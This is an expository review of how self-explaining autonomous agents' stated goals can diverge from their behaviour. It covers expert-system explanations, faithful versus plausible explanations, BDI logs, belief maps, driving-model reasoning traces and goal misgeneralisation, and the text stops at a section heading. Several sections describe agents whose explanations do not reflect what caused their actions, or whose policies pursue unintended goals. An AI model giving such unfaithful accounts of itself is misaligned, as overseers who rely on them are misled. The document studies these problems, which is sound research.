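# Consistency Between Stated Goals and Observed Behaviour in Explainable Autonomous Agents

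## Agents that explain themselves and what consistency means

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and repeatedly chooses actions without a person picking each one. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars and language models that operate a computer. Some agents can also explain, when asked, why they took a particular turn or dropped a task, often by naming a goal. In many designs, the part that writes the explanation is separate from the part that chose the action, so the explanation can name a goal the agent is not pursuing. Consistency here means that what an agent states about its goals or decisions fits what it does.

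Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, gave the name "explainable agency" to an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. In one of their examples, a military robot abandons a high-priority goal for another, and its commander wants a justification. They thought such a robot should be able to list the options it considered while planning, report what it did and how that related to its goals, and describe how it adapted when events departed from the plan, all in terms people find familiar. To make this possible, they wanted the agent to store its choices and the reasons for them as it made them.

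### The parts of a self-explaining agent

An agent's policy is the rule or network that maps what it observes to its next action. Programmers can write a policy by hand or train one. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward that scores the results. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The finished policy need not contain any statement of what the reward was for.

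Action selection is the part of the agent that chooses its actions. In a simple agent this is the policy, while a more elaborate agent may also have a planner or a safety filter. The explanation module is the part that explains why the agent acts. It may be a separate program, a separate model or a separate output of the model that selects actions. The module contains a goal model, which represents what the agent is trying to achieve. A stated goal is a goal that the module attributes to the agent in a particular explanation.

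Suppose a hospital robot collects medicines and blood samples and takes them to the wards. Its explanation module outputs "I deliver urgent items first", but a nurse who has watched the robot for a week thinks it goes to whichever item is nearest. Both accounts predict the same trip when the urgent item is also the nearest, so much of the robot's ordinary behaviour cannot show which is right. The robot's turns at forks in the corridor can distinguish the two accounts. At each fork, a left turn leads to the urgent item, which fits the module's account, and a right turn leads to the nearest item, which fits the nurse's.

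The goal model in this robot might be a single line that an engineer copied from the hospital's specification. Adding that line did not change the policy. If the training reward was one point per delivery, the policy may well favour short trips, and the module's explanations will still refer to urgency.

### Why explanation split off from reasoning

The first programs to explain themselves, called expert systems, had little or no such gap. They gave advice in a narrow field by applying rules that specialists had supplied. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on treating infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by its builders Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), describes how MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, through if-then rules, and asked the physician for facts along the way. It kept a tree of its goals, with the rules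 it had tried under each. A physician could type WHY instead of answering a question, and MYCIN would print the rule it was trying to apply, translated into English.

In one printout, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught the infection in hospital. When the user types WHY, it replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection came from outside the hospital, the rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" for one family of bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the higher-level goal, and HOW shows the rules used to establish a fact. MYCIN displays the same rules it runs, so its explanations have little room to diverge from its behaviour.

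Users still struggled with early rule traces. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, listed four complaints about them: they copied the structure of the knowledge base, they were long and repetitive, they gave fine detail to people who wanted an overview, and they were not adapted to what the user already knew. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, described a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly too large a dose. When asked how it had allowed for a patient's thyroid condition, the program listed what it had added to and deleted from several internal lists and reported setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but never plainly stated that it was going to lower the dose.

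Worse, the reasons were often missing from the program altogether. In informal trials in 1979, a user asked why the digitalis program recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was facing surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The programmer had needed that fact to write the code, but the code ran without it. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, found the same gap in MYCIN. Its trace accurately showed what the system was doing, but not why it established that a patient had meningitis before asking whether the meningitis was bacterial. The experts' strategy of moving from general diseases to specific ones was recorded only in the order of clauses in a rule.

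Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, held that a trace suited the engineers who maintained a system and few other people. A good explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add further knowledge, so they made explanation a separate problem-solving process. After the expert system reached a conclusion, this second process worked out a path from the data to that conclusion. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, argued that human experts do much the same. They remember only part of how they solved a problem, and when asked, they rebuild an account from that partial memory and other sources such as textbook knowledge. On this approach, the explainer may substitute a simpler strategy if the system's real one is too complicated for a given user. Wick also saw a benefit for the reasoning itself, since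 a second route to the same answer can reveal something the first one missed.

Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, describe a tool that justified plans for machining metal parts without looking at how the planner had arrived at them. They asked whether this deceived the user. They conceded the objection for developers, who need the trace to check that the planner works correctly, but thought that end users mostly need to know whether the plan is any good. For end users, how far the proposed plan and the plan favoured by the explainer's arguments each lie from the best plan matters more than how far the planner and explainer lie from each other. The tool could even criticise a plan and report that the user's alternative was better.

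This seems right for lathe plans, where people can inspect the whole plan before anyone cuts metal, but it carries over badly to the hospital robot. A nurse who hears "I deliver urgent items first" has no finished plan to inspect and will rely on that statement when deciding whether to send a blood sample by robot or on foot. The distance that Kühn and Birk could neglect therefore has to be small for the nurse.

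William Swartout and Johanna Moore took the opposite side and required fidelity. Moore and Paris (1991) stated in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* that people can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the explainer must generate its text from the same knowledge that the system uses to solve problems. Text that a programmer writes in advance is inadequate because the system changes and nobody can guarantee that the text will still match it. Swartout had made this point a decade earlier about programs whose code and explanations could change independently. The robot's one-line goal model has the same weakness, because engineers can retrain the policy for speed and leave the line about urgency unchanged.

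Swartout's XPLAIN system addressed unreadable traces by adding to the knowledge shared by the program and its explanations. It held medical facts (low potassium can trigger a dangerous heart rhythm, and so can digitalis) and general principles (if a finding worsens a drug's dangerous effect, lower the dose when the finding is present). An automatic programmer combined the two to write the advice program and recorded each step. When a physician asked why the program wanted a potassium level, the system gave the medical reason from which the code had been derived. Labels on the bookkeeping steps let the explainer leave them out. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris described the later framework, which also derived specific actions from explicit principles and recorded the derivation.

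In 1998, Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues observed in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that developers had been slow to adopt the Swartout and Moore framework, probably because writing out abstract principles looked like a burden with no benefit to the system's main job. Reconstruction, meanwhile, required a second component to repeat much of the reasoning the first had already done. Their compromise between the two approaches was a separate representation designed for explanation, which the expert system filled in as it reasoned.

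Wick was right that a perfectly accurate trace can fail to help a user understand, and Swartout and Moore were right that a reconstructed account comes with no assurance that its reasons influenced the system's behaviour. Swartout and Moore's remedy is hard to apply to a trained neural network, though, because nobody wrote down principles from which its weights follow. Current designs also differ considerably in how much of the policy the explanation module can read. Reconstruction has new advocates too. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) favours explanations that make sense in the user's context over exhaustive algorithmic detail, although it would give up completeness but keep fidelity. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) propose treating a language model's explanations of itself as arguments to weigh, but they still hold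 that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The usual terms for this dispute come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). A faithful explanation accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the output, while a plausible explanation convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. Its training rewards it for sounding like those people and does not tie its sentences to the model it is supposed to explain. The robot's module would be this kind of generator if engineers trained it on hospital porters' descriptions of their own rounds.

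Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness cannot be tested by asking users what they think of an explanation or by seeing whether it helps them. Users cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning unless they already understand the model, in which case they would not need the explanation. To show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with this system because a sensible-looking explanation is a sign of a correct answer, but the highlighted words had no special role in the decision. On this view, the ratings of clarity and trust that Langley and colleagues expected to use in evaluating agents measure plausibility.

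Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. The robot's module might be reliable on most days but wrong when the battery is low, and simply calling it "unfaithful" would hide that difference.

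Whatever the degree, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that the explanation must be able to fail the check. If the robot's makers can wait until it has collected an item to decide that the item was urgent, no turn it takes at any fork can count against the explanation, so someone has to define "urgent" before the robot moves.

### Agreement and cause

"The robot does what it says" can mean two things. The weaker meaning is that the robot's words and actions agree. For example, the module states that urgent items come first, and the robot turns left at each fork, toward the urgent item. The stronger meaning, and the only one that counts as faithfulness, is that the robot turns left because the item is urgent.

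An agent's behaviour can match its stated goal even when that goal did not cause the behaviour. If most deliveries during training lay down left-hand corridors, the policy may have learned only to turn left. Every turn the robot makes at these forks would then fit the stated goal, even though urgency plays no part in the choice. Observing more turns would not expose the problem, because the urgent item is always on the left in this building. Moving the urgent item to the right would expose it, because the robot would still turn left. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes a similar situation in language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The text may set out a valid path to the answer without being the computation that produced it.

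An explanation can also name the real cause of behaviour that an onlooker would judge inconsistent with it. Say a clerk puts the urgent tag on the wrong item. The robot reads the tag and turns right, towards an item that nobody needs in a hurry. To the nurse, the robot appears to contradict its stated goal, but the tag did cause the turn, and the explanation accurately reports how the policy chose. Herrewijnen and colleagues note the equivalent for language models, which can give a wrong answer along with an accurate account of the reasoning behind it. The fault is in the tag, so retraining the policy or rewriting the explanation would be the wrong repair. Whether this counts as an inconsistency depends partly on how the goal is worded. The behaviour fits "I deliver items tagged urgent first" but would not fit the same statement about items that patients urgently need.

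A mismatch is strong evidence against a stated goal once someone has ruled out bad tags, blocked corridors and similar problems. A match is weaker evidence for the goal, and it gets weaker the more other policies would have made the same turns. Finding the cause generally means deliberately changing something, such as which side the urgent item is on, and seeing whether the action changes too. Even then the evidence is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give conclusions that vary across tasks and models.

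Some users don't need the causal claim. If the building's layout won't change, a ward manager who wants to know when samples will arrive can probably rely on agreement between the robot's stated goal and its behaviour. But if the hospital plans to move the pharmacy to the other side of the corridor next month, the manager needs to know whether the robot responds to urgency or just turns left.

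## Choosing what the explanation module reads

The hospital robot's explanation module reads its one-line goal model and nothing from the policy. Most designs give the module more to read, such as a log of the agent's decisions, a table the agent filled in during training, the policy's behaviour in a simulator, or text the agent writes before it acts. The choice matters a lot for consistency, because a module that never receives the reason for an action can only guess at it.

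Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed way to classify them. One common distinction is between intrinsic explanations, where people can read the policy itself (as a set of rules, for example), and post hoc explanations, which a method constructs after training. This distinction leaves out much of what a builder needs to know about stated goals. It seems more useful to ask what the module in each design reads, what forces its output to agree with action selection, and what drawbacks the design has.

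### Reading a BDI agent's log

A BDI agent is programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are stored facts such as "there is an obstacle ahead", its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Programmers also give it a library of plans, and it starts a plan when its beliefs satisfy the plan's conditions. As with MYCIN's rules, the explanation module can display the same beliefs, goals and plans that the agent used.

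Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, design such a system for places like nuclear waste stores. Their example is a wheeled rover that patrols waypoints among steel drums and takes a radiation reading at each one. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions. The agent and an Explainer share a unit called the Central Executive, which receives information from every other part of the rover. Neural networks handle narrower tasks, such as recognising objects in camera images.

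Suppose the rover sets off from Waypoint A towards Waypoint B but ends up at Waypoint C, and its operator asks why. The Explainer starts from the turn towards C and finds the plan that produced it. It then looks up what triggered the plan: a belief, based on a sensor reading, that an obstacle lay between A and B, and a rule against collisions. The answer can cite the obstacle and the rule, and include a camera image for the operator to check. The wider goal, to take a reading at every waypoint, is also in the agent's records, so the Explainer does not need a second copy that might go out of date.

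Some questions are about actions the agent never took. An inspector might ask why the rover can't go to a point right beside a drum. The log has no entry for this, so the Explainer has the agent evaluate the instruction as a "dry run", without moving, and reports the condition that blocks it. Programmers would have to modify the agent's reasoning cycle to allow this. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the architecture when they described it.

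Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, formalise the chain of "why" questions. Agents written in their small language, SimpleBDI, repeatedly update their beliefs from what they observe, select the highest-priority plan whose conditions hold, and carry out that plan, which can change their beliefs as well as trigger an action. SimpleBDI treats a goal as a belief, and a plan can list it among its conditions. The agent would not have selected such a plan without the goal, so a stated goal taken from those conditions meets the stronger, causal meaning of consistency.

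Asking why an action happened leads to a plan, asking why the agent chose the plan leads to beliefs, and asking why it held a belief leads either to an observation or to an earlier plan that added the belief. Dennis and Oren prove that these questions must eventually stop, because they keep moving back in time and the log has a first entry. They also prove that if two parties disagree about which action the agent took, some dialogue will reveal the cause of the disagreement: a plan that one of them lacks, a difference in priorities, or a different observation.

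In one of Dennis and Oren's examples, a rover has to drive to a waypoint, continue to a site and drill for a sample, but it stops at the waypoint. The questioner expected it to move on at step 17 because it was at the waypoint, had the goal of reaching the site and was on safe terrain. The rover's side agrees about the position and the goal but not the terrain. When asked why, it replies that the rover observed at step 15 that the terrain was no longer safe. Two software agents generated this exchange, although the printout labels one of them "human". Both applied the language's rules without error, which real users may not do, and Dennis and Oren chose this dialogue over many less focused ones.

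In their other example, an inspection robot has one plan for checking walls and another for checking barrels, with equal priority. SimpleBDI picks at random between equal plans, and the robot checks the barrels. The log contains a full explanation of why the robot was able to check the barrels, but no reason for choosing them over the wall, so a faithful module would have to report that the plans were tied.

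### Preferences and contrastive answers

People often want to know why an agent did one thing instead of another. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) answers such questions using a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into the sub-goals and actions that could achieve it. The running example is an agent that can get coffee from a staff kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. To explain an action, the method collects the goals above it in the tree, the conditions that made it possible, the failed conditions that ruled out alternatives, and "valuings", which are preferences for the chosen option over others that were available.

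Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card and gets coffee from the kitchen. If a user asks why it fetched the card, the method returns six factors, including the goal of getting kitchen coffee, the fact that a colleague called Ann was out of her office, and a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. If the user asks why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the method returns only the facts that the agent's card was available and that the agent prefers using its own. It omits everything that applies equally to both cards. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of these contrastive answers stayed about the same once the full explanation exceeded ten factors.

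The goals and conditions in these answers come from the tree and the agent's record. The valuings are less reliable because the basic rule infers them from the choice itself. If the agent passed over an available alternative, the rule infers that the agent valued it less. For the inspection robot, this rule would report a preference for barrels although the robot had picked at random. Winikoff notes that programmers can add explicit information about values to the tree. A builder who wants faithful valuings should probably do that and make sure that plan selection uses the same information.

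Choosing what the explanation module reads is worth some trouble because valuings are both what users most want to hear and what the module can most easily make up. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, showed people several explanations of why a phone assistant had bought them a bus ticket. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that participants preferred an explanation by about eleven, while including a belief roughly doubled them.

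Winikoff also tested the contrastive answers on people, analysing responses from 104 participants who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone and received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Contrastive explanations led to higher trust than full ones for both systems, by about half a point on a five-point scale. However, participants preferred the contrastive version in only two of the six scenarios and the full version in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. Preferences may have been mixed because a contrastive answer assumes a particular alternative and the reader may have had a different one in mind, so it helps to let users name the alternative themselves.

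More surprisingly, neither type of explanation raised trust significantly above what participants reported without one. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations put readers off. Software generated both types from the same trees, so the difference in trust between them is weak evidence about their accuracy. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against using people's reactions to measure faithfulness.

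### Systems with more than one component

The BDI explanations above trace a decision back only as far as an observation. If the rover's camera software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, an explanation drawn from the log will still be correct about why the rover went to Waypoint C, but it won't include the software's mistake. Winikoff points out in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* that most explanation methods cover a single component, while real autonomous systems have several.

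One example in the paper is a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. An investigator asks why it didn't stop and learns that another car was close behind and that no alternative manoeuvre was possible. After further questions, the investigator learns that the system prioritised avoiding the cars around it because its image-processing module had failed to recognise the pedestrian, who was partly hidden by packages. If the decision-making component were the only one with an explainer, the investigator would learn only about the priority and might try to change it, even though the fault was in the image processing.

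Winikoff proposes giving each component its own explainer and its own recorder, or "black box". A single interface passes the user's questions to the right explainer, and an answer can refer to another component so that follow-up questions go there. The system could also tag each action with the component that chose it. Tagging becomes difficult when a decision passes through several components, because naming only the last one would give an incomplete account. In the collision, the sensing component might decide against braking and hand over to a set of rules. The rules might then reject a lane change and hand over to a planner, which might choose to slow down and hit the obstacle as the least bad option.

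An explainer that reads only the recorder stays separate from the system, but the recorder may have to store a lot of data. An explainer that can also query the component needs less. For instance, it could show the image classifier several variants of a picture to find out why it missed the pedestrian. Questions about what the car did not do are harder still to answer, because the recorder must have kept the rejected options or the explainer must be able to reconstruct them. Winikoff presents these as open research problems.

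A log would work well for the hospital robot if engineers wrote the robot's choice of deliveries as plans and left recognition and steering to neural networks. The explanation "I deliver items tagged urgent first" could then come from a condition that the robot actually checked.

### Recording expected outcomes during training

A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually has no plans to log. Many such agents instead choose the action with the highest Q-value, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action in the current state and acting as well as possible afterwards. An explanation module generally cannot identify which outcome the agent was heading for from Q-values alone.

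Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that an agent's intended outcome cannot in general be recovered from its Q-values. Their counterexample, which uses an abstract agent, can be restated with the hospital robot. The robot is at a fork in the corridor, and neither turn earns any points. On the left, it can deliver a blood sample for 2 points or a letter for 1. On the right, it can deliver medicine for 2 points or a letter for 1. Once the robot has learned these rewards, both turns have a Q-value of 2, so a module that reads only these values cannot determine whether the robot will deliver the sample or the medicine. Observing which way the robot turns would be enough here, but not if another stretch of corridor is added before the fork, because driving down that corridor also has a value of 2 and can lead to either delivery.

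The result shows only that the outcome can't be recovered from Q-values alone. A module that also had a map of the building could predict most trips by following the highest values from corridor to corridor, except where there are ties like this one. Yau and colleagues discuss methods that simulate an agent forward in this way, but they want to recover the outcomes the agent learned to expect during training, which may differ from those it would reach now. They trained one blackjack player on a small, fixed set of past games, and it stopped taking cards too early. Their record of its expectations showed that this was because it expected another card to take it over 21 more often than a well-trained player did.

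To obtain this record, Yau and colleagues have the agent keep a second table while it learns. In standard Q-learning, the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in state s′ and updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

Here b is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount γ sets how much later rewards count. The second table, which they call a belief map and write as H(s, a), lists how often the agent expects to visit every state and action after starting with a in s. Its update has the same form:

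H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α (1(s, a) + γ H(s′, b) − H(s, a))

The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 in the entry for the current state and action and zeros everywhere else. So where the Q-value update adds a reward, the map update adds a visit. Yau and colleagues call the map consistent with the Q-values when, for every state and action,

vec(H(s, a)) · vec(R) = Q(s, a)

R is the table of rewards, and "vec" means writing a table out as a list. The Q-value must equal the sum of the expected visits, each multiplied by its reward.

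Suppose the robot turns left and delivers the sample on every trip, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. Both tables start at zero. The Q-value and map for turning left at the fork then change as follows.

| Left turns so far | Q-value of turning left | Expected visits: left turn (reward 0) | Expected visits: sample delivery (reward 2) | Visits × rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
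| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Very many | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second and last columns match in every row. The proof is by induction. Both sides start at zero, so they agree initially. Multiplying the map's update by the rewards gives the Q-value's update, so if the sides agreed before a step, they still agree after it. The proof requires the reward to depend only on the current state and action.

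After enough trips in both directions, the map for a left turn contains the sample delivery and the map for a right turn contains the medicine, although both Q-values are 2. The explanation module can now report which outcome each turn leads to, which the Q-values don't show. Multiplying by the rewards also helps it separate goals from things that happen along the way. The robot expects to make the left turn on every sample delivery trip, but the turn earns no reward, so the product is zero.

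Passing the consistency check does not by itself show that a map belongs to a given action. If someone swapped the maps for left and right, each would still multiply out to 2 and pass the check, but the module would name the wrong delivery. The check can still expose bookkeeping errors. The shared update ties the map to the agent because it uses the same experiences and the same choice of next action as the Q-values.

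The guarantee also fails for deep Q-learning, where neural networks replace the tables. The networks start from random weights, so the two sides do not agree at the start and the induction has no base case. Yau and colleagues found that the deep version still gave informative maps in simple tasks, such as a simulated taxi collecting a passenger, but acknowledged that it could attribute the wrong intention to an agent and lead people to make unnecessary or harmful corrections.

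The main drawback is that the agent has to build the map as it trains, so the method cannot explain an existing policy trained without one. The tables also grow quickly. With 1,000 combinations of state and action, the maps need a million entries. Yau and colleagues consider the approach best suited to small problems that people can easily visualise. Even then, the map contains states rather than goals in words, so someone has to interpret a cluster of expected visits as "deliver the blood sample".

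### Describing the policy from outside

An easier option is to train a separate model to talk about the agent as a person would, which makes explanation a kind of translation. *Rationalization* (2017) introduced this idea as "AI rationalization", which means explaining the agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. People do not always have access to the causes of their own behaviour, and the paper does not require an agent's explanation to reveal literally how it decided.

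Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained such a translator for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They collected over 2,000 pairs of moves and reasons by having 60 people play the game and explain each move aloud. A neural network learned from these pairs to turn the state of the game and the latest move into a sentence. For a move to the right, one version produced "I moved right to be more centered", followed by the explanation that this would leave more time to react to cars. This output states a goal, but as with the text generator in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, nothing in the training tied that goal to an agent's policy.

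Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that their rationales do not necessarily reveal how an agent decides, and that the method trades accuracy for speed. Their user studies tested plausibility, and 128 participants rated the generated rationales well above randomly chosen ones. The moves participants judged came from human players, so the ratings could not show whether the rationales matched an agent's policy.

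Another of their results is more worrying for consistency. They built one generator that saw only a seven-by-seven window around the frog and another that saw the whole board. They had found that a learning agent could play well with only a limited window. When 65 new participants compared the two generators, 48 had more confidence in the agent when its rationales drew on the whole board, and 15 when they drew on the window. If the agent itself sees only the window, the more popular generator can cite logs and trucks that played no part in the agent's choice. A builder can avoid this particular error by giving the explanation module no more of the scene than the policy receives.

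Newer systems replace the translator with a general-purpose language model that can examine the policy. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains a trained controller for two pumps that feed four connected water tanks. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and one language model picks an analysis tool. One tool estimates how much each input, such as a tank's water level, contributed to the controller's action. Another simulates the controller's future behaviour and splits the expected reward into parts. Others simulate what would happen under different actions or a different controller. A second language model then explains the resulting charts.

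This design is tied to action selection much more closely than the Frogger translator is, because its tools run or analyse the actual policy. The written explanation is tied less closely, because the model that writes it also receives a description of the tanks and an instruction to relate the charts to that description. It could therefore draw a claim from the description that the charts do not support. Kim and colleagues report that their best model matched about 97% of test questions to the right type of analysis. This figure measures how often the system chose the right tool. They judged whether its explanations were true only by reading examples.

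One of those explanations covers how the simulated controller first reduced the error in one tank's level and later the errors in both. The system described this as the agent's order of priorities, which may be right. But the tanks are connected, so water flowing between them could produce the same order, and the chart alone does not rule this out.

However, the approach needs no retraining and works on a finished policy if the builder has a simulator and access to the policy network. Policy graphs need only recorded states and actions and a list of candidate goals (Montese, *Explaining Agent Intentions*, 2026). For modules that work from outside, reporting what the tools measured ("in simulation, the robot went to the nearest item in most trials") is probably safer than presenting it as a goal.

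### Reasoning written before the action

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and outputs physical actions. Many recent driving models of this kind first write a reasoning trace, for example that a pedestrian is entering a crosswalk and the car should slow down. They then output a trajectory, a series of points for the car to drive through. The trace, which serves as the explanation, and the trajectory are separate outputs of the same model. Because the trace comes first, it could be one of the causes of the trajectory, unlike a self-report that a language model writes after acting (sometimes called a confession), which can't have caused the action.

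How the text connects to the part that selects actions determines whether it can influence the driving. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of connection.

The model AutoVLA produces its reasoning and actions in a single sequence. A language model generates text in small units called tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it. AutoVLA adds tokens that stand for physical movements. It writes its reasoning first and then the movement tokens, so it predicts the trajectory partly from its own words. An engineer can edit a sentence of the reasoning, leave everything else unchanged and let the model continue from there.

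The two Alpamayo models use a separate action network. A language model writes a single sentence linking a cause to a manoeuvre, such as slowing down because of speed bumps. The action network is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a trajectory over many small steps, drawing on the language model as it does so. Because the language model has processed the camera images as well as its own sentence, the action network may receive information about the scene that the sentence does not include, and it can learn to rely on that information.

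ORION's planner does not take the text as input. The language model answers a series of questions about the scene and then produces an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the information the planner needs. The text can still affect the plan indirectly, because it is in the language model's context before the planner starts, and Manalu and colleagues treat ORION's trajectory as depending on it in this way. But the text that a passenger reads need not carry the same content as the embedding that the planner uses. In OmniDrive, which Manalu and colleagues left out of their tests, the planner receives no input from the reasoning.

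None of these connections forces the action to follow the text. Even in AutoVLA, the text is only one input beside the camera images and the car's recent motion, and the model may learn during training to plan without it. Experiments on these models suggest that this happens often, and *CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes the reasoning in current driving models as running in parallel with the trajectory. A builder could make the planner depend on the text by giving it no other input, but the car would probably drive worse, because a sentence about a stopped truck rarely includes the truck's exact distance.

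The hospital robot's engineers could therefore work on consistency at different stages. Writing the delivery choices as plans takes the most work at the start and gives the most reliable stated goals. Belief maps suit a small policy they haven't trained yet. If the policy is finished and they can't replace it, they can describe it from outside, but someone will have to test every stated goal.

| What the module reads | What ties it to action selection | Main costs and gaps |
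|---|---|---|
| Log of a BDI agent's beliefs, goals and plans | The agent checks the same goals and conditions when it selects a plan | Programmers must write the plans; the log stops at observations; the module may invent preferences |
| Belief map built during training | The map and the Q-values share their updates; the proof covers tables only | Needs training from the start; tables grow quickly; someone must put the goals into words |
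| Game state and latest move, through a model trained on people's reasons | Nothing, beyond describing the same move | Cheap and fast; needs human explanations; may cite things the agent cannot see |
| Results of tools that analyse or simulate a finished policy | The tools run the real policy; nothing guarantees the final wording | Needs a simulator and access to the policy; no retraining |
| Reasoning text in the same sequence as the actions | The text is an input to the actions, but the model can learn to ignore it | The model must write text before it acts |
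| Reasoning text from a language model that feeds a separate action network | The action network draws on the language model, which also holds information from the images | Two networks to train; the action may depend on things the text omits |
| Reasoning text beside an embedding that the planner reads | At most an indirect effect of the text on the embedding | People cannot read the embedding to compare it with the text |

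## How stated goals come apart from behaviour

The hospital robot's module outputs "I deliver urgent items first", but the robot sets off with a letter for the nearest ward. The policy may have learned a different goal, or a safety controller may have overruled the planner. The robot may have drifted away from its goal during a long shift. It may have computed where to go without using the sentence, or the module may have picked the sentence to suit the nurse. These cases look the same to an observer, but retraining the policy would fix only some of them, so a builder needs to know how each arises and how to tell them apart.

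### The policy learned a different goal

If an engineer copies the training reward into the goal model, the recorded goal may differ from the one the policy learned. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a video game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this example to show that a policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is exactly right.

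The statement "I am collecting the coin" would have been true on every training level. A belief map of the kind Yau and colleagues proposed would not have exposed the problem either, because during training the agent collected the coin whenever it reached the end of a level.

How often must the two goals come apart in training before the policy learns the right one? Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a simple bound. Scale the scores so that they run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal costs the agent something. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each of these, so its average score satisfies

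best possible score − actual score ≤ α × 1 = α

Training rarely finds the best policy. If it can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is at most ε, then it could end with a policy that has the wrong goal. The bound does not show that it will.

A simulated mouse was trained to find cheese in mazes, where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in around 10% of the training levels. In a second task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, exceptions in about 1% of levels were enough. Langosco and colleagues had found 2% sufficient in a coin-collecting game. The required share evidently depends on the task, so a builder can't rely on a few unusual training examples to make an agent pursue its stated goal.

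A policy with the wrong goal can still behave consistently. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, most with two targets in succession and the rest with one. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects with 100 attempts per pair. Although training had not taught the agents to choose between objects in this way, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one was reached first more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

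The agents' preferences also depended on their whole training history. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and the agents kept preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. If this carries over from toy mazes to larger systems, a hospital robot trained to deliver meals and then blood samples might still favour meal trolleys. A goal model that listed only the latest objective would omit this preference.

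An agent whose behaviour departs from its stated goal still acts competently but pursues a different goal, mostly in layouts that differ from those it trained on. To detect this, a tester needs situations in which the stated goal and other possible goals lead to different behaviour. In one evaluation, Abdel Sadek and colleagues created 122 versions of a maze by moving the cheese while keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. This method works if the tester can guess which other goal the agent might be pursuing. Brown and Young's approach of testing every pair of objects requires less guesswork, but it would be harder to use in a hospital, which has far more than the 24 kinds of object they tested.

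### A controller overrides the logged goal

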